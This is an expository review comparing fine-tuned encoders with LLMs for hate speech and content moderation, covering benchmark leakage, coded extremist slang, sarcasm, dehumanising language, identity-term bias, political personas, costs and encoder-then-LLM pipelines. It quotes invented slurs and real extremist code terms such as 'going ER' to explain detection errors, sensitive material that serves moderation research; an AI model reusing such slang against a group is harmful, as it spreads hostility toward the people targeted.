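Shubeli and colleagues could check whether the test texts were in the training data of OLMo, an openly available LLM, because that data is public. They searched its main training collection for each text and counted a match if the whole text or any run of 13 words appeared. They found matches for 56% of the Davidson texts, 60% of HatEval and 34% of HateXplain. Most of these matches do not necessarily reveal the annotators' label, because a tweet on an ordinary web page appears without it. Between 0.2% and 0.7% of the texts also appeared in the data later used to train OLMo to follow instructions, mostly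 in classification exercises that include the label.

OLMo was not consistently more accurate on texts that were in its training data. Those texts also differ from the rest in type and in the share that is hateful, so the comparison cannot show whether OLMo had memorised them. Shubeli and colleagues therefore removed every matching text from a fourth benchmark, ToxiGen, which left 880. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo scored an AUC of 0.870 on these, close to its 0.873 on the other three benchmarks, while BERT models trained on other datasets averaged 0.632. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain all of the zero-shot advantage, at least for this model. However, ToxiGen's sentences are fairly easy to classify, and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo scored 0.357 on them, worse than guessing.

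Keeping the test posts private is a simpler defence. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues did this for every South Slavic test except sentiment, which was already public. Zero-shot LLMs also beat the fine-tuned encoder most clearly on sentiment. This may be because sentiment is the most familiar of the three tasks, but the LLMs may also have seen some of the answers.

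## Coded language, sarcasm and mentions of groups

Some posts cause errors on any platform because their wording doesn't match their meaning, such as a hostile post with no hostile words or a friendly post that contains a slur. The table sorts such posts into six kinds, with an invented example of each. In these examples, members of one forum call Norlanders "snowbirds", and "Norrie" is a slur for Norlanders.

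| Kind of text | Example | Harmful? | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group vocabulary | "Too many snowbirds in this town" | yes | miss |
| Sarcasm | "Great, another Norland family on our street. Just what we needed" | yes | miss |
| Implied hostility | "I count the spoons after a Norlander has been to dinner" | yes | miss |
| Reclaimed slur | "Proud Norrie, and so is my mum" | no | false alarm |
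| Quotation and counter-speech | "He called Norlanders lazy. What a disgraceful thing to say" | no | false alarm |
| Plain mention | "My Norlander neighbours are coming to dinner" | no | false alarm |

Coded words, sarcasm and implied hostility mostly lead to misses, because the posts lack the slurs and threats that make other harmful posts easy to detect. Reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and plain mentions of a group mostly lead to false alarms, because they share vocabulary with hateful posts. An encoder learns both errors from its training data. An LLM has been trained on far more text and usually gets the literal meaning right, but it may not know a code that outsiders rarely explain. Neither can tell whether the writer of "Proud Norrie" is a Norlander reclaiming the slur.

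### Words that only insiders understand

In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models know the vocabularies that extremist forums develop. They collected 19.4 million public posts from Stormfront and from Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. They used a statistical method to pick out 3,050 words per forum that members used distinctively. For each forum, a sociologist who specialises in such groups judged whether each word, used in a neutral setting, would suggest that the writer was a member. Words that suggest membership aren't necessarily hateful. For example, one Incels post advises readers to "gymcel to looksmaxx", which means to exercise to improve their looks.

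The researchers asked seven openly available LLMs from the Gemma, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen families which of the words were in-group language. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did best on both forums. The last row of the table gives the score a model would get by answering yes to every word.

| | Incels | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| In-group words among the 3,050 | 1,401 | 399 |
| F1 of Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
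| F1 for answering yes every time | 0.63 | 0.23 |

Llama scores higher on Incels than on Stormfront, but so does the baseline, and Llama's lead over the baseline is much larger on Stormfront. Many Incels words are also easy to spot because members build them from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without 570 such words, the best score on Incels fell to 0.71.

De Kock and colleagues' shortest prompt only defined in-group language and gave the word to classify. F1 rose by about 10% when they added the annotators' full instructions, including the forum's name and ideology. Adding one or ten posts that contained the word raised recall but lowered precision, with no consistent gain in F1. The researchers suggest that the models labelled more words as in-group language because the prompt linked the posts to the forum. The pattern was similar when the models had to pick the in-group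 words out of a whole post.

Sample posts helped far more when the task was to define a word. Experts rated 300 of Llama 3.3's definitions for each forum and prompt. On Incels, 44.7% were correct with the shortest prompt and 90.3% with ten posts. On Stormfront, 73.5% were correct with ten posts, hardly more than with one, possibly because Stormfront members rely more on acronyms and symbols that context doesn't explain. Sample posts can also mislead the model. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten of its sample posts were about helicopters, and one sample post sometimes led to a worse definition than none.

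Mistakes in decoding slang can hide violent content. Llama 3.3 translated "going ER", incel slang for committing mass murder of women, as experiencing extreme emotional distress or rage. A moderator who believed that translation might leave up a post that jokes about killing.

De Kock and colleagues tried a different remedy with XLM-T, a multilingual encoder already adapted to social media. They continued its original training, which consists of predicting hidden words and needs no labels, on about nine million posts from each forum. They then fine-tuned it on a separate collection of labelled posts, mostly jihadist and far-right, to rate how radical each post was on a six-level scale and how urgently it called for intervention on a five-point scale.

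On the six-level scale, macro-F1 for English posts rose from 56.4 to 60.0 after training on both forums, and to 62.1 in the best set-up, which used Incels posts and had the encoder also predict the post's ideology. On the urgency scale, it rose from 64.6 to 66.7 with both forums but fell to 63.8 with Stormfront alone. The best figures were picked from a dozen set-ups per task, so they are probably partly due to chance. The gains also appeared on text from ideologies other than those of the two forums, which suggests the encoder learned more than a list of code words.

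De Kock and colleagues gave the LLMs and the encoder different tasks, so their study doesn't establish which handles coded language better. The results show that adding context to the prompt improves the LLMs and that adding unlabelled forum posts to training improves the encoder. A single expert labelled each forum's words. Both forums' slang changes quickly, so a model adapted to posts up to November 2024 will gradually go out of date.

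### Meaning between the lines

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of model on sarcasm and implied meaning, though its subject is how Reddit users respond to false claims. The researchers labelled 900 comments about three claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated false or mostly false: that one couple owns nearly all of California's water, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach, and that a deported man's tattoos proved his gang membership. A third of the comments support the claim ("belief"), a third correct it ("fact-check") and a third do neither ("other").

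They fine-tuned RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT on four fifths of the comments and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every comment. The LLMs classified the same comments zero-shot in April 2026. The table gives F1 for each class. The last row is a baseline that always answers "belief".

| | Belief | Fact-check | Other | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
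| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Always "belief" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

RoBERTa beat Haiku, the best zero-shot model, by 0.12, and about half of that lead came from the belief class. Lee and colleagues explain that people who correct a claim leave clear signs, such as "actually" or a cited source, while people who believe it tend to show this through anger or sarcasm. But as the last row of the table shows, RoBERTa's F1 of 0.52 on belief is barely above the score for always answering "belief", so it didn't detect implied belief well either. Unlike that baseline, though, RoBERTa also recognised the other two classes.

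Much of the LLMs' trouble seems to come from the labels available to them. The prompt didn't specify which claim a comment was about, and the label for belief was "spreads misinformation". The annotators' category was much wider, covering public outrage and hostility to billionaires for the water claim, and ridicule and political jokes for the bleach claim. An LLM could therefore reasonably label a joke about bleach as not spreading misinformation.

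Lee and colleagues also tried labels written for each claim, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for the water story. Sonnet's macro-F1 on that story rose from 0.38 to 0.65, close to RoBERTa's 0.69, and its F1 on belief reached 0.72. Averaged over the three claims, Sonnet scored 0.57 with the specific labels and RoBERTa scored 0.62. The researchers attribute Sonnet's poor result with the generic labels to safety training that makes it less likely to label a comment as misinformation. But Sonnet declined to classify only five of the 900 comments, and a mismatch between the label and the category would produce the same low score. The researchers also wrote the specific labels after reading the annotated comments, so the LLMs had some help from labelled data.

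These scores don't apply to hate speech detection. Believing a false story about water is not an attack on anyone, and RoBERTa was trained on comments about the same three claims it was tested on, whereas a hate speech detector has to handle new targets and events. But hostility, like belief, is probably often expressed only through anger or irony, and a prompt that names a category without describing how people express it will probably miss many of those cases.

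GPT-4 has similar difficulties with the tone of online arguments. In March 2026 Green, Shea and colleagues, in *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance*, compared GPT-4 with human annotators on YouTube and X comments, using four styles of prompt. They also examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Definitions in the prompt sometimes helped, but GPT-4 still made four kinds of mistake:

- It missed cultural euphemisms. "Let's go Brandon", which Joe Biden's opponents use in place of an obscene insult, is a well-known euphemism of this type.
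- It struggled with internet slang.
- It confused the targets of attacks, for example whether a commenter was attacking a person or what that person had posted.
- It gave reasons that didn't follow a consistent logic.

Confusion about the target matters most for hate speech, because "this is garbage" may refer to a video, its maker or the group the maker belongs to. Newer models also make errors about targets. When Wang and Song tested four LLMs on HateCheck in September 2026, all four got the same sentences wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These shared errors were concentrated on abuse of individuals, which the models counted as hate speech but HateCheck does not. A majority vote among several LLMs would not correct such errors.

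### Dehumanising language

Dehumanising language describes people as less than human, for example as vermin or germs. It can be as subtle as implying that a group doesn't feel pain. *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) tests whether LLMs can distinguish it from other hate speech, and was later updated with models from 2025. The researchers mixed all 906 dehumanising texts from an existing collection with 906 texts that were hateful in other ways, mostly insults.

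Of four LLMs, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well, and its scores depended on how the researchers counted its answers. In the zero-shot test, it answered true or false for each group a text mentioned. In the few-shot test, it saw five examples and could answer "blatant", "subtle" or "none". The shares in the table were calculated from the reported accuracy and F1 scores.

| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Dehumanising texts flagged | Other hateful texts flagged | Accuracy |
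|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 97% | 88% | 54% |
| Five examples, counting "blatant" and "subtle" | 98% | 91% | 54% |
| Five examples, counting only "blatant" | 92% | 35% | 78% |

Without examples, Claude treated nearly all hatred as dehumanising. The paper attributes the rise in accuracy from 54% to 78% to few-shot prompting, but with the same five examples, accuracy stayed at 54% when "subtle" answers counted as dehumanising. The improvement came from adding "subtle" as a possible answer. Claude put most of the ordinary insults in that category, so the researchers could exclude them, which is similar to raising an encoder's threshold.

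The other models did worse. The best results were 68% for Qwen2.5 and 58% for Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at about 50%, which is chance, even on an easier set in which more than half of the non-dehumanising texts contained no hatred. On that set it flagged about 70% of the dehumanising texts and about 70% of the rest. A technical fault, such as pairing answers with the wrong texts, could produce that pattern, so this result is weak evidence about GPT-4.1-mini's ability.

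The models' errors also varied with the targeted group. They often mislabelled other hate speech against gay men, Chinese people and trans people as dehumanisation, and they often missed dehumanisation of refugees, immigrants and South Asians. These errors would distort the results for researchers comparing which groups face dehumanising propaganda before an outbreak of violence.

### Dialect, group names and counter-speech

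Trained detectors often treat a group's name or way of speaking as a sign of hatred. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media*, fine-tuned BERT on two collections of tweets labelled for racism, sexism, hate and offensive language. When they ran it on other tweets, BERT assigned these categories more often to tweets in African American English than to tweets in standard American English. These other tweets had no hate labels, so the experiment measures how often BERT flagged each dialect and does not directly measure false alarms. But it seems unlikely that speakers of one dialect write so much more hate speech, and earlier studies had found that annotators' labels in such collections are biased against African American English.

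To reduce the bias, Mozafari and colleagues gave each training tweet a weight that weakened the link between particular phrases and labels. Suppose that a phrase common in African American English appears in 80 tweets labelled offensive and 20 labelled harmless. An encoder that relied on the phrase alone would learn a score of 0.8 for it. If each harmless tweet counts four times as much in the loss, the weighted share becomes

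80 / (80 + 4 × 20) = 0.5

and the phrase no longer points either way. The actual method has to balance a great many phrases at once. It reduced the gap between the two sets of tweets significantly but didn't remove it.

Names of groups cause the same problem. *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?* (Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević, 2024) tested Perspective on about 57,000 comments in English, French and German that experts had labelled antisemitic or not. Perspective rated each comment for "identity attack", a category for hateful comments about someone's identity. The table gives the median score, with the number of comments in brackets.

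| | No mention of Jews or Israel | Mentions Jews or Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Not antisemitic | 0.15 (45,761) | 0.59 (7,769) |
| Antisemitic | 0.49 (969) | 0.64 (2,522) |

A harmless comment that mentioned Jews or Israel typically scored higher than an antisemitic comment that didn't. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective would flag at least 3,885 of the 7,769 harmless comments that contained such words, which is more than the 3,491 antisemitic comments in the whole collection. Raising the threshold to the 0.7 that Perspective's makers recommended would miss about 70% of the antisemitic comments. The scores for plain toxicity were no better, with 75% of antisemitic comments below 0.5. Steffen and colleagues also found that Perspective tends to penalise counter-speech, so people who object to antisemitism risk having their replies removed.

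The comparison of medians doesn't prove that the words themselves raise the score, since comments about Israel may be angrier than others. But two of the researchers had earlier found that adding such words to German texts raised their scores significantly, which supports the idea that the words have an effect of their own.

Fine-tuning on suitable data helped. The team trained GPT-3.5 and an encoder similar to BERT to recognise antisemitism, using labelled English comments, many of which relied on allusion or irony. GPT-3.5 reached an F1 above 0.7 and did significantly better than the encoder, including on comments about other events and from other sources. Both models were trained on labelled examples, so the result is evidence that a larger model makes better use of them, but it doesn't show that an LLM can do without them.

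For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services for the same faults in 2024, using more than five million queries. The table compares posts from SBIC, where much of the hatred is implicit, with posts from HateXplain, where most of it is explicit.

| | SBIC: false-alarm rate | SBIC: missed | HateXplain: false-alarm rate | HateXplain: missed |
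|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.0% | 53.4% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Amazon | 12.9% | 25.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Perspective | 21.8% | 55.0% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| Microsoft | 32.0% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| Google | 50.3% | 22.4% | 76.8% | 4.0% |

Every service missed a larger share of the hateful posts in SBIC than in HateXplain, but raised more false alarms on HateXplain. In HateXplain, offensive words and group names appear in harmless posts as well as hateful ones, while SBIC's stereotypes often contain neither. The services relied heavily on identity terms such as "black", and they over-flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts relating to Jewish people, only 200 of which were toxic. The services also missed a lot of implicit hatred of LGBTQIA+ people, so a filter can remove a group's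 harmless posts while leaving up subtle abuse of that group.

### The same sentence about different groups

LLMs are less easily misled by the name of a group. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, Perspective, and the moderation filters of OpenAI and Mistral on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates, each about one of 125 groups. Each system returned a hate score between 0 and 1 or a rating that the researchers converted to that scale. For openly positive sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's filter averaged around 0.1. Mistral's filter even scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, which suggests that the group's name determined the score. Zhang and colleagues' finding that LLaMA-2 and Mixtral over-flagged harmless statements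 about certain groups may therefore reflect older models or less clearly harmless sentences.

Claude and OpenAI's filter scored positive sentences containing slurs very differently. For sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" with racial slurs, especially those for Black people, Claude's scores were between 0.86 and 1.00 and the filter's were between 0.02 and 0.14. Either reading is defensible, because someone outside the group who writes such a sentence is probably being offensive, while a member may be reclaiming the word, and the sentence alone doesn't show who wrote it.

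The systems disagreed just as much about hostile sentences. For identical sentences about "woke people", the average score was 0.42 from OpenAI's filter, 0.46 from GPT-4o, 0.54 from Claude and 0.94 from Mistral's filter. The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Scores were generally higher for attacks based on sexual orientation, race or gender than for attacks based on education or special interests. This matches most legal definitions, which cover race but not education. The prompt did not define hate speech, so the study measures how much the models' own definitions differ and cannot show which model is right.

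Wang and Song's test does include right answers. They used 421 HateCheck sentence patterns that come in seven versions, identical except for the group named. For each group they subtracted the average error rate on the other six from the group's own error rate:

excess error = error rate for the group − mean error rate for the other six groups

The sentences differ only in the group they name, so any difference in miss rates comes from the group's name. Of the 325 hateful patterns, Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed 30 (9%) when the target was women and fewer than 1% on average for the other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two of the sentences about women. Fine-tuned BERT models had the same weakness in 2021, misclassifying abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups.

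Wang and Song also compared the models' stated reasons. When a sentence ended with "women like you", Hy4's explanation described it as personal dislike of one individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 patterns it missed. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but here they fit the errors. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't close the gap. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and one model missed more hatred of immigrants when the definition was in its prompt. A platform that adds a list of protected groups to its prompt should therefore check how well the model detects hatred of groups that aren't on the list.

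False alarms seemed more common for some groups, but most of the difference disappeared once Wang and Song compared identical sentences. It had come mainly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Studies that use different texts for each group may therefore give misleading comparisons. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports, for example, that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier based on Meta's Llama, had an F1 of 89.6 on hatred concerning religion but 78.3 on hatred concerning sexuality. Part of that gap may come from harder sentences about sexuality.

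### Political personas and safety training

A user can also change an LLM's classifications by giving it a political identity. *SubData* (2024) describes an experiment in which Llama, Mistral and Qwen models classified statements about various groups while playing left-leaning or right-leaning characters. All three flagged more statements when playing left-leaning characters, which looks like a lower threshold for every group. Averaged over both kinds of character, Llama flagged 49% of the statements, Mistral 36% and Qwen 20%, so the choice of model can matter as much as the wording of the prompt.

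In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 again flagged more posts when playing a left-leaning character, whichever political side the posts attacked. Two larger models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 32B, instead flagged more hateful attacks on their character's own side, whether left or right.

Safety training seems to make models less easily influenced by political personas. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared heavily safety-trained LLMs with "uncensored" ones that have had little of that training. Political personas influenced the safety-trained models less. Those models also classified hate speech more accurately, with a "strict accuracy" of 69.0% against 64.1%, even though the uncensored models have no built-in reluctance to discuss it.

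The size of this advantage is uncertain. In the first preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) reported 78.7% for the safety-trained models and the same 64.1% for the others, so the revision cut the gap from 14.6 points to 4.9. The two sets of models may also differ in more than their safety training, so the published paper attributes the difference to the models as released, not to safety training alone. Resistance to personas is useful only if the model's default view is sound, and accuracy still differed widely between target groups. Irony caused serious errors in both safety-trained and uncensored models, and the models were so overconfident that their stated certainty was a poor guide to when they were wrong.

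## Cost, speed and using the two together

An LLM provider charges for every post, whereas most of an encoder's cost comes at the start, from labeling its training data. Which is cheaper therefore depends on the number of posts. A team can also combine the two by sending the LLM only the posts that the encoder classifies with low confidence.

### Time and price per thousand texts

In *Large Language Models For Text Classification*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify 1,000 employee reviews by whether the writer worked remotely. RoBERTa took about 15 seconds and reached an F1 of 84%, while GPT-4 Turbo took more than 2,500 seconds and reached 88%. GPT-4 Turbo's time includes any wait at OpenAI's end, and RoBERTa's excludes training, so the ratio of about 170 probably exaggerates the difference in computing speed.

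Two later tests found smaller gaps. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) at Walmart sorted 10,000 survey answers into 16 topics. RoBERTa took 12 minutes and GPT-3.5 took 340. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) timed models on HateCheck's hate speech sentences, sent one at a time. The models included Laya, an openly available classifier built on the encoder ModernBERT. In all three tests, the encoders ran on an Nvidia T4, a modest chip.

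| Texts | Encoder, seconds per 1,000 | LLM, seconds per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee reviews (Kostina and colleagues) | RoBERTa, 15 | GPT-4 Turbo, over 2,500 |
| Survey answers (Mathur and colleagues) | RoBERTa, 72 | GPT-3.5, 2,040 |
| HateCheck (Paschalides and colleagues) | Laya, 54 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 910; GPT-6 Sol, 1,500 |

GPT-6 Sol took a median of 1.4 seconds per sentence and Laya took 0.05. These delays matter little to a researcher working through old forum threads, who can send an LLM many requests at once, but they matter more on a site that checks each comment before publishing it.

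The HateCheck run cost $1.18 per thousand sentences with GPT-6 Sol, $0.12 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.03 with Jev, a hosted service that only picks from a list of answers. Jev's macro-F1 was within 1.6 points of Sol's on HateCheck but seven points lower on a collection that people had written to fool classifiers.

Putting several texts in one prompt also saves money, because they share the instructions. Mathur and colleagues cut the cost of labelling 10,000 answers with GPT-3.5 from $16 to $4.80 by putting 20 answers in each prompt. With 50 per prompt, the cost fell to $3.40, but GPT-3.5 returned no label for 41.5% of the answers.

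### When an encoder pays for itself

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a day, and each request has 600 tokens of input (the instructions and the post) and 10 tokens of output. On OpenAI's price list, GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. One post then costs

600 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 + 10 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.000065

which comes to $6.50 a day. GPT-6 Sol, at $2 and $10 per million, costs $130 a day, and GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50, costs $650.

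*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) prices one label from an Amazon service at 8 cents. If three people label each of the encoder's 10,000 training posts, the labels cost $2,400. Renting a GPU to run the encoder adds an assumed $10 a day. At the speeds in the table, one T4 would process 100,000 posts in two hours or less.

days to break even = labelling cost / (LLM's daily cost − encoder's daily cost)

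| | 100,000 posts a day | 1 million posts a day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | never, the LLM is cheaper | 44 days |
| GPT-6 Sol | 20 days | 2 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 days | under 1 day |

The break-even time depends heavily on the price of labels. Mathur and colleagues estimated that RoBERTa's 30,000 labelled answers cost about $11,000, or 37 cents each. At that price, the 30,000 labels in this example would cost $11,100, and breaking even with Sol would take 93 days.

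LLM prices change even faster. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July, to $0.20 and $1.20 per million tokens. The cut increased the time the encoder in this example would need to pay for itself against Luna from about 43 days to about 750. GPT-6 Luna, released in September, costs half the reduced price per input token, so at this volume the encoder would never pay for itself.

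The calculation leaves out engineers' time, the labelled test set that either method needs, and the cost of checking flagged posts, which can be much larger than the model's fee. On HateXplain's 1,924 test posts, GPT-5.6 Luna found 94% of the hateful posts with a precision of 49%, while GPT-6 Sol found 78% with a precision of 64%. Luna caught about 95 more hateful posts and raised about 320 more false alarms. Its fees were roughly $2 lower, but having people check all the extra flagged posts at 8 cents each would cost $33.

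### An encoder first, then an LLM, then people

In a two-stage design, the cheap encoder scores every post, with its threshold set low so that it misses few harmful ones. The expensive LLM classifies only the posts the encoder flags, and people review only those the LLM also flags.

Take 100,000 posts, of which 1% are harmful. Suppose the encoder has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the LLM a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

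| | Harmful posts left | Harmless posts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| After the encoder | 950 | 9,900 | 9% |
| After the LLM | 855 | 495 | 63% |

Both rates multiply:

recall = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855
false-alarm rate = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

The combination misses more harmful posts than either model alone, but its false-alarm rate is a tenth of the LLM's. GPT-6 Sol would process 10,850 posts a day instead of 100,000, which would cut its bill from $130 to about $14. Most of the saving is in human review. At 8 cents a post, reviewing everything the encoder flagged would cost $868 a day, while reviewing only the posts that remain after the LLM filters them would cost $108.

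Multiplying the rates assumes that the two models' errors are independent, meaning that the LLM is as likely to misclassify a harmless post that the encoder got wrong as one that it got right, and likewise for harmful posts. Real models probably share some errors, since a harmless post that quotes a slur can mislead both. If the LLM flagged 30% of the encoder's false alarms instead of 5%, reviewers would get 2,970 harmless posts and precision would fall to 22%. Shared misses matter less, because combined recall would be 90% if the LLM missed every harmful post that the encoder missed, and 85% if the two missed entirely different posts.

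It is hard to set the encoder's threshold reliably for a target recall. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) reports that an earlier method often missed its target because such thresholds are usually set on small samples. If a team picks a threshold that catches 38 of 40 harmful posts, the measured recall is 95%, but the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. When 1% of posts are harmful, the team would have to label about 4,000 random posts to find even 40 harmful ones.

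Another design sends the LLM the posts on which the encoder is least confident, whichever label the encoder predicts. Mathur and colleagues passed answers to GPT-3.5 only when RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5%, compared with 96% for RoBERTa alone and 83% for GPT-3.5 alone, and cost 4.4% as much as using GPT-3.5 for everything.

The results on hate speech are similar but less consistent. Paschalides and colleagues replaced Laya's answers with GPT-6 Sol's on the 20% of texts where Laya was least certain. Macro-F1 rose from 0.658 to 0.729 on the deliberately difficult collection, from 0.696 to 0.721 on Measuring Hate Speech and from 0.730 to 0.763 on HateXplain. Sol alone scored 0.897 on the difficult collection, so many of the more certain answers kept from Laya must have been wrong. Replacing the same answers with GPT-5.6 Luna's lowered the score on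 HateXplain to 0.714. Paschalides and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not time the combined system.

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system that TikTok uses to moderate videos. The first stage compares each new video with a bank of known harmful ones and drops 97.5% of the traffic. A fine-tuned model that handles both images and text then judges the rest, using 1.5% of the computation needed to run it on everything. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the volume of automatic moderation rose by 41% and precision by 19%. However, the team drew its offline test videos from those that had passed the first stage, so the offline scores don't account for harmful videos that stage missed, a risk the team acknowledges.

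### Google's test with human reviewers

Thomas and colleagues studied how an LLM could support Google's own reviewers. They used 50,000 English comments that reviewers had already judged: 10,000 each for hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation, and 10,000 that broke no rule. They gave two versions of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 LLM, the relevant policy and prompted them for a yes-or-no answer on whether each comment broke it.

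The larger version did best when its prompt included five similar comments that had already been judged. Its accuracy against the reviewers' verdicts was 91.1% for hate speech and for violent extremism, 90.1% for harassment and 98.2% for election misinformation. Mislabeling one of the five examples lowered accuracy on election misinformation by 4.6 points relative to hand-picked examples. Putting all four policies in one prompt without examples lowered accuracy by 2 to 14 points, depending on the policy.

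Half of the comments in each test broke the rules. On hate speech, the model had a recall of 94.8%, a false-alarm rate of 12.7% and a precision of 88%. Precision would fall to 45% if only one comment in ten broke the rules.

Thomas and colleagues propose five ways to join the LLM to human review. They simulated four of them on the same balanced data and left the fifth for a live trial:

| Use | What the LLM does | Simulated result |
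|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | removes clearly harmless comments before people see them | removed 85% to 99% of harmless comments at 95% recall |
| Rapid escalation | acts on clear violations without waiting for a person | caught 49% to 99.7% of violations at 95% precision |
| Autonomous rating | decides alone | 90% to 98% accuracy |
| Checking reviewers | sends a comment for another opinion when it disagrees with the reviewer | disagreed on 7.4% of verdicts |
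| Assisting reviewers | highlights the words that may break a rule | live trial only |

Rapid escalation was limited because no threshold gave 99% precision on hate speech or harassment. To test the LLM as a check on human reviewers, the researchers judged 400 cases where the two disagreed. They sided with the LLM on 49% of the hate speech cases and with the reviewer on 43%, but on violent extremism they sided with the reviewer on 50% and the LLM on 34%. The remaining cases lacked context. The researchers were not trained reviewers, so this is modest evidence that the LLM can find human mistakes.

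The live trial used a queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies, in which about 90% of reports were unfounded. The team condensed the policies into one prompt and deliberately broadened them. For example, a rule against stereotyping people by race could become a rule against mentioning anyone's race. On 2,700 reported items over 30 days, the LLM could have removed 41.5% of the queue while keeping 95.1% of the violations. The same reviewers could then handle about 1.7 times as many reports (1 / 0.585). This gain is much smaller than in the simulation, since the LLM could have removed only about 46% of the harmless reports. Harmless comments that get reported probably look more harmful than random harmless comments.

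In a separate trial, reviewers who had opted in saw the LLM's keywords highlighted in the text. Compared with their own work in the previous two weeks, their recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, and they took no longer. Each period covered a little over 500 items. No group worked without highlights at the same time, so some other change between the two periods could have caused some or all of the improvement.

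### LLM labels for training an encoder

An LLM can also label the training posts once, and an encoder trained on them can then do the daily classification. At the prices above, GPT-6 Sol would label all 10,000 posts for $13 instead of $2,400.

Shubeli and colleagues' BERT models lost accuracy on a new dataset, so they had LLaMA-3 label posts from that dataset and fine-tuned BERT on those labels. This improved BERT substantially, whereas training BERT on its own predictions lowered its mean AUC from 0.672 to 0.647. Combining LLM labels with human labels for randomly chosen posts also worked better than using the same number of human labels alone, and the benefit was clearest when there were few human labels.

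*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human and GPT labels for training encoders to detect hate speech on TikTok. With 3,800 labels from each source, encoders trained on GPT labels did as well as those trained on human labels, or slightly better. With 24,774 GPT labels, which cost a tenth as much as the 3,800 human ones, three of the four encoders scored 0.024 to 0.045 higher in macro-F1 than they did with the human labels. The fourth scored higher with the human labels.

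An encoder trained on an LLM's labels can copy the LLM's mistakes. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human ones on 7,838 texts. They differed on 13.6%, and in 70% of those cases GPT-5-mini had called a harmless text hateful. An encoder trained on these labels would probably over-flag too, just as one trained on human labels would pick up a habit the annotators share. Testing it against other GPT-5-mini labels would not reveal the problem, so the test set should have human labels.

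*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) also found that, on four general benchmarks, BERT trained on LLM labels was less accurate, varied more between training runs and stopped improving earlier. Dropping low-confidence labels, or combining several LLM labels per text, recovered only 60% to 75% of the lost performance and did not make training more stable. The TikTok result is more encouraging, partly because that study used far more LLM labels than human ones, and perhaps also because its LLMs were newer.

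### Filters for individual users

Retraining an encoder is impractical when every user wants a different filter, because each user would need a separately trained copy of the model. For example, some users may want to block angry posts about politics that others may enjoy.

Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, changed the examples in an LLM's prompt instead. They used small open models, mainly Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to detect toxic comments, spam and negative sentiment. With 128 examples in the prompt, Llama's F1 on toxicity was 0.971, about the same as the 0.969 for a BERT model fine-tuned on 4,000 comments.

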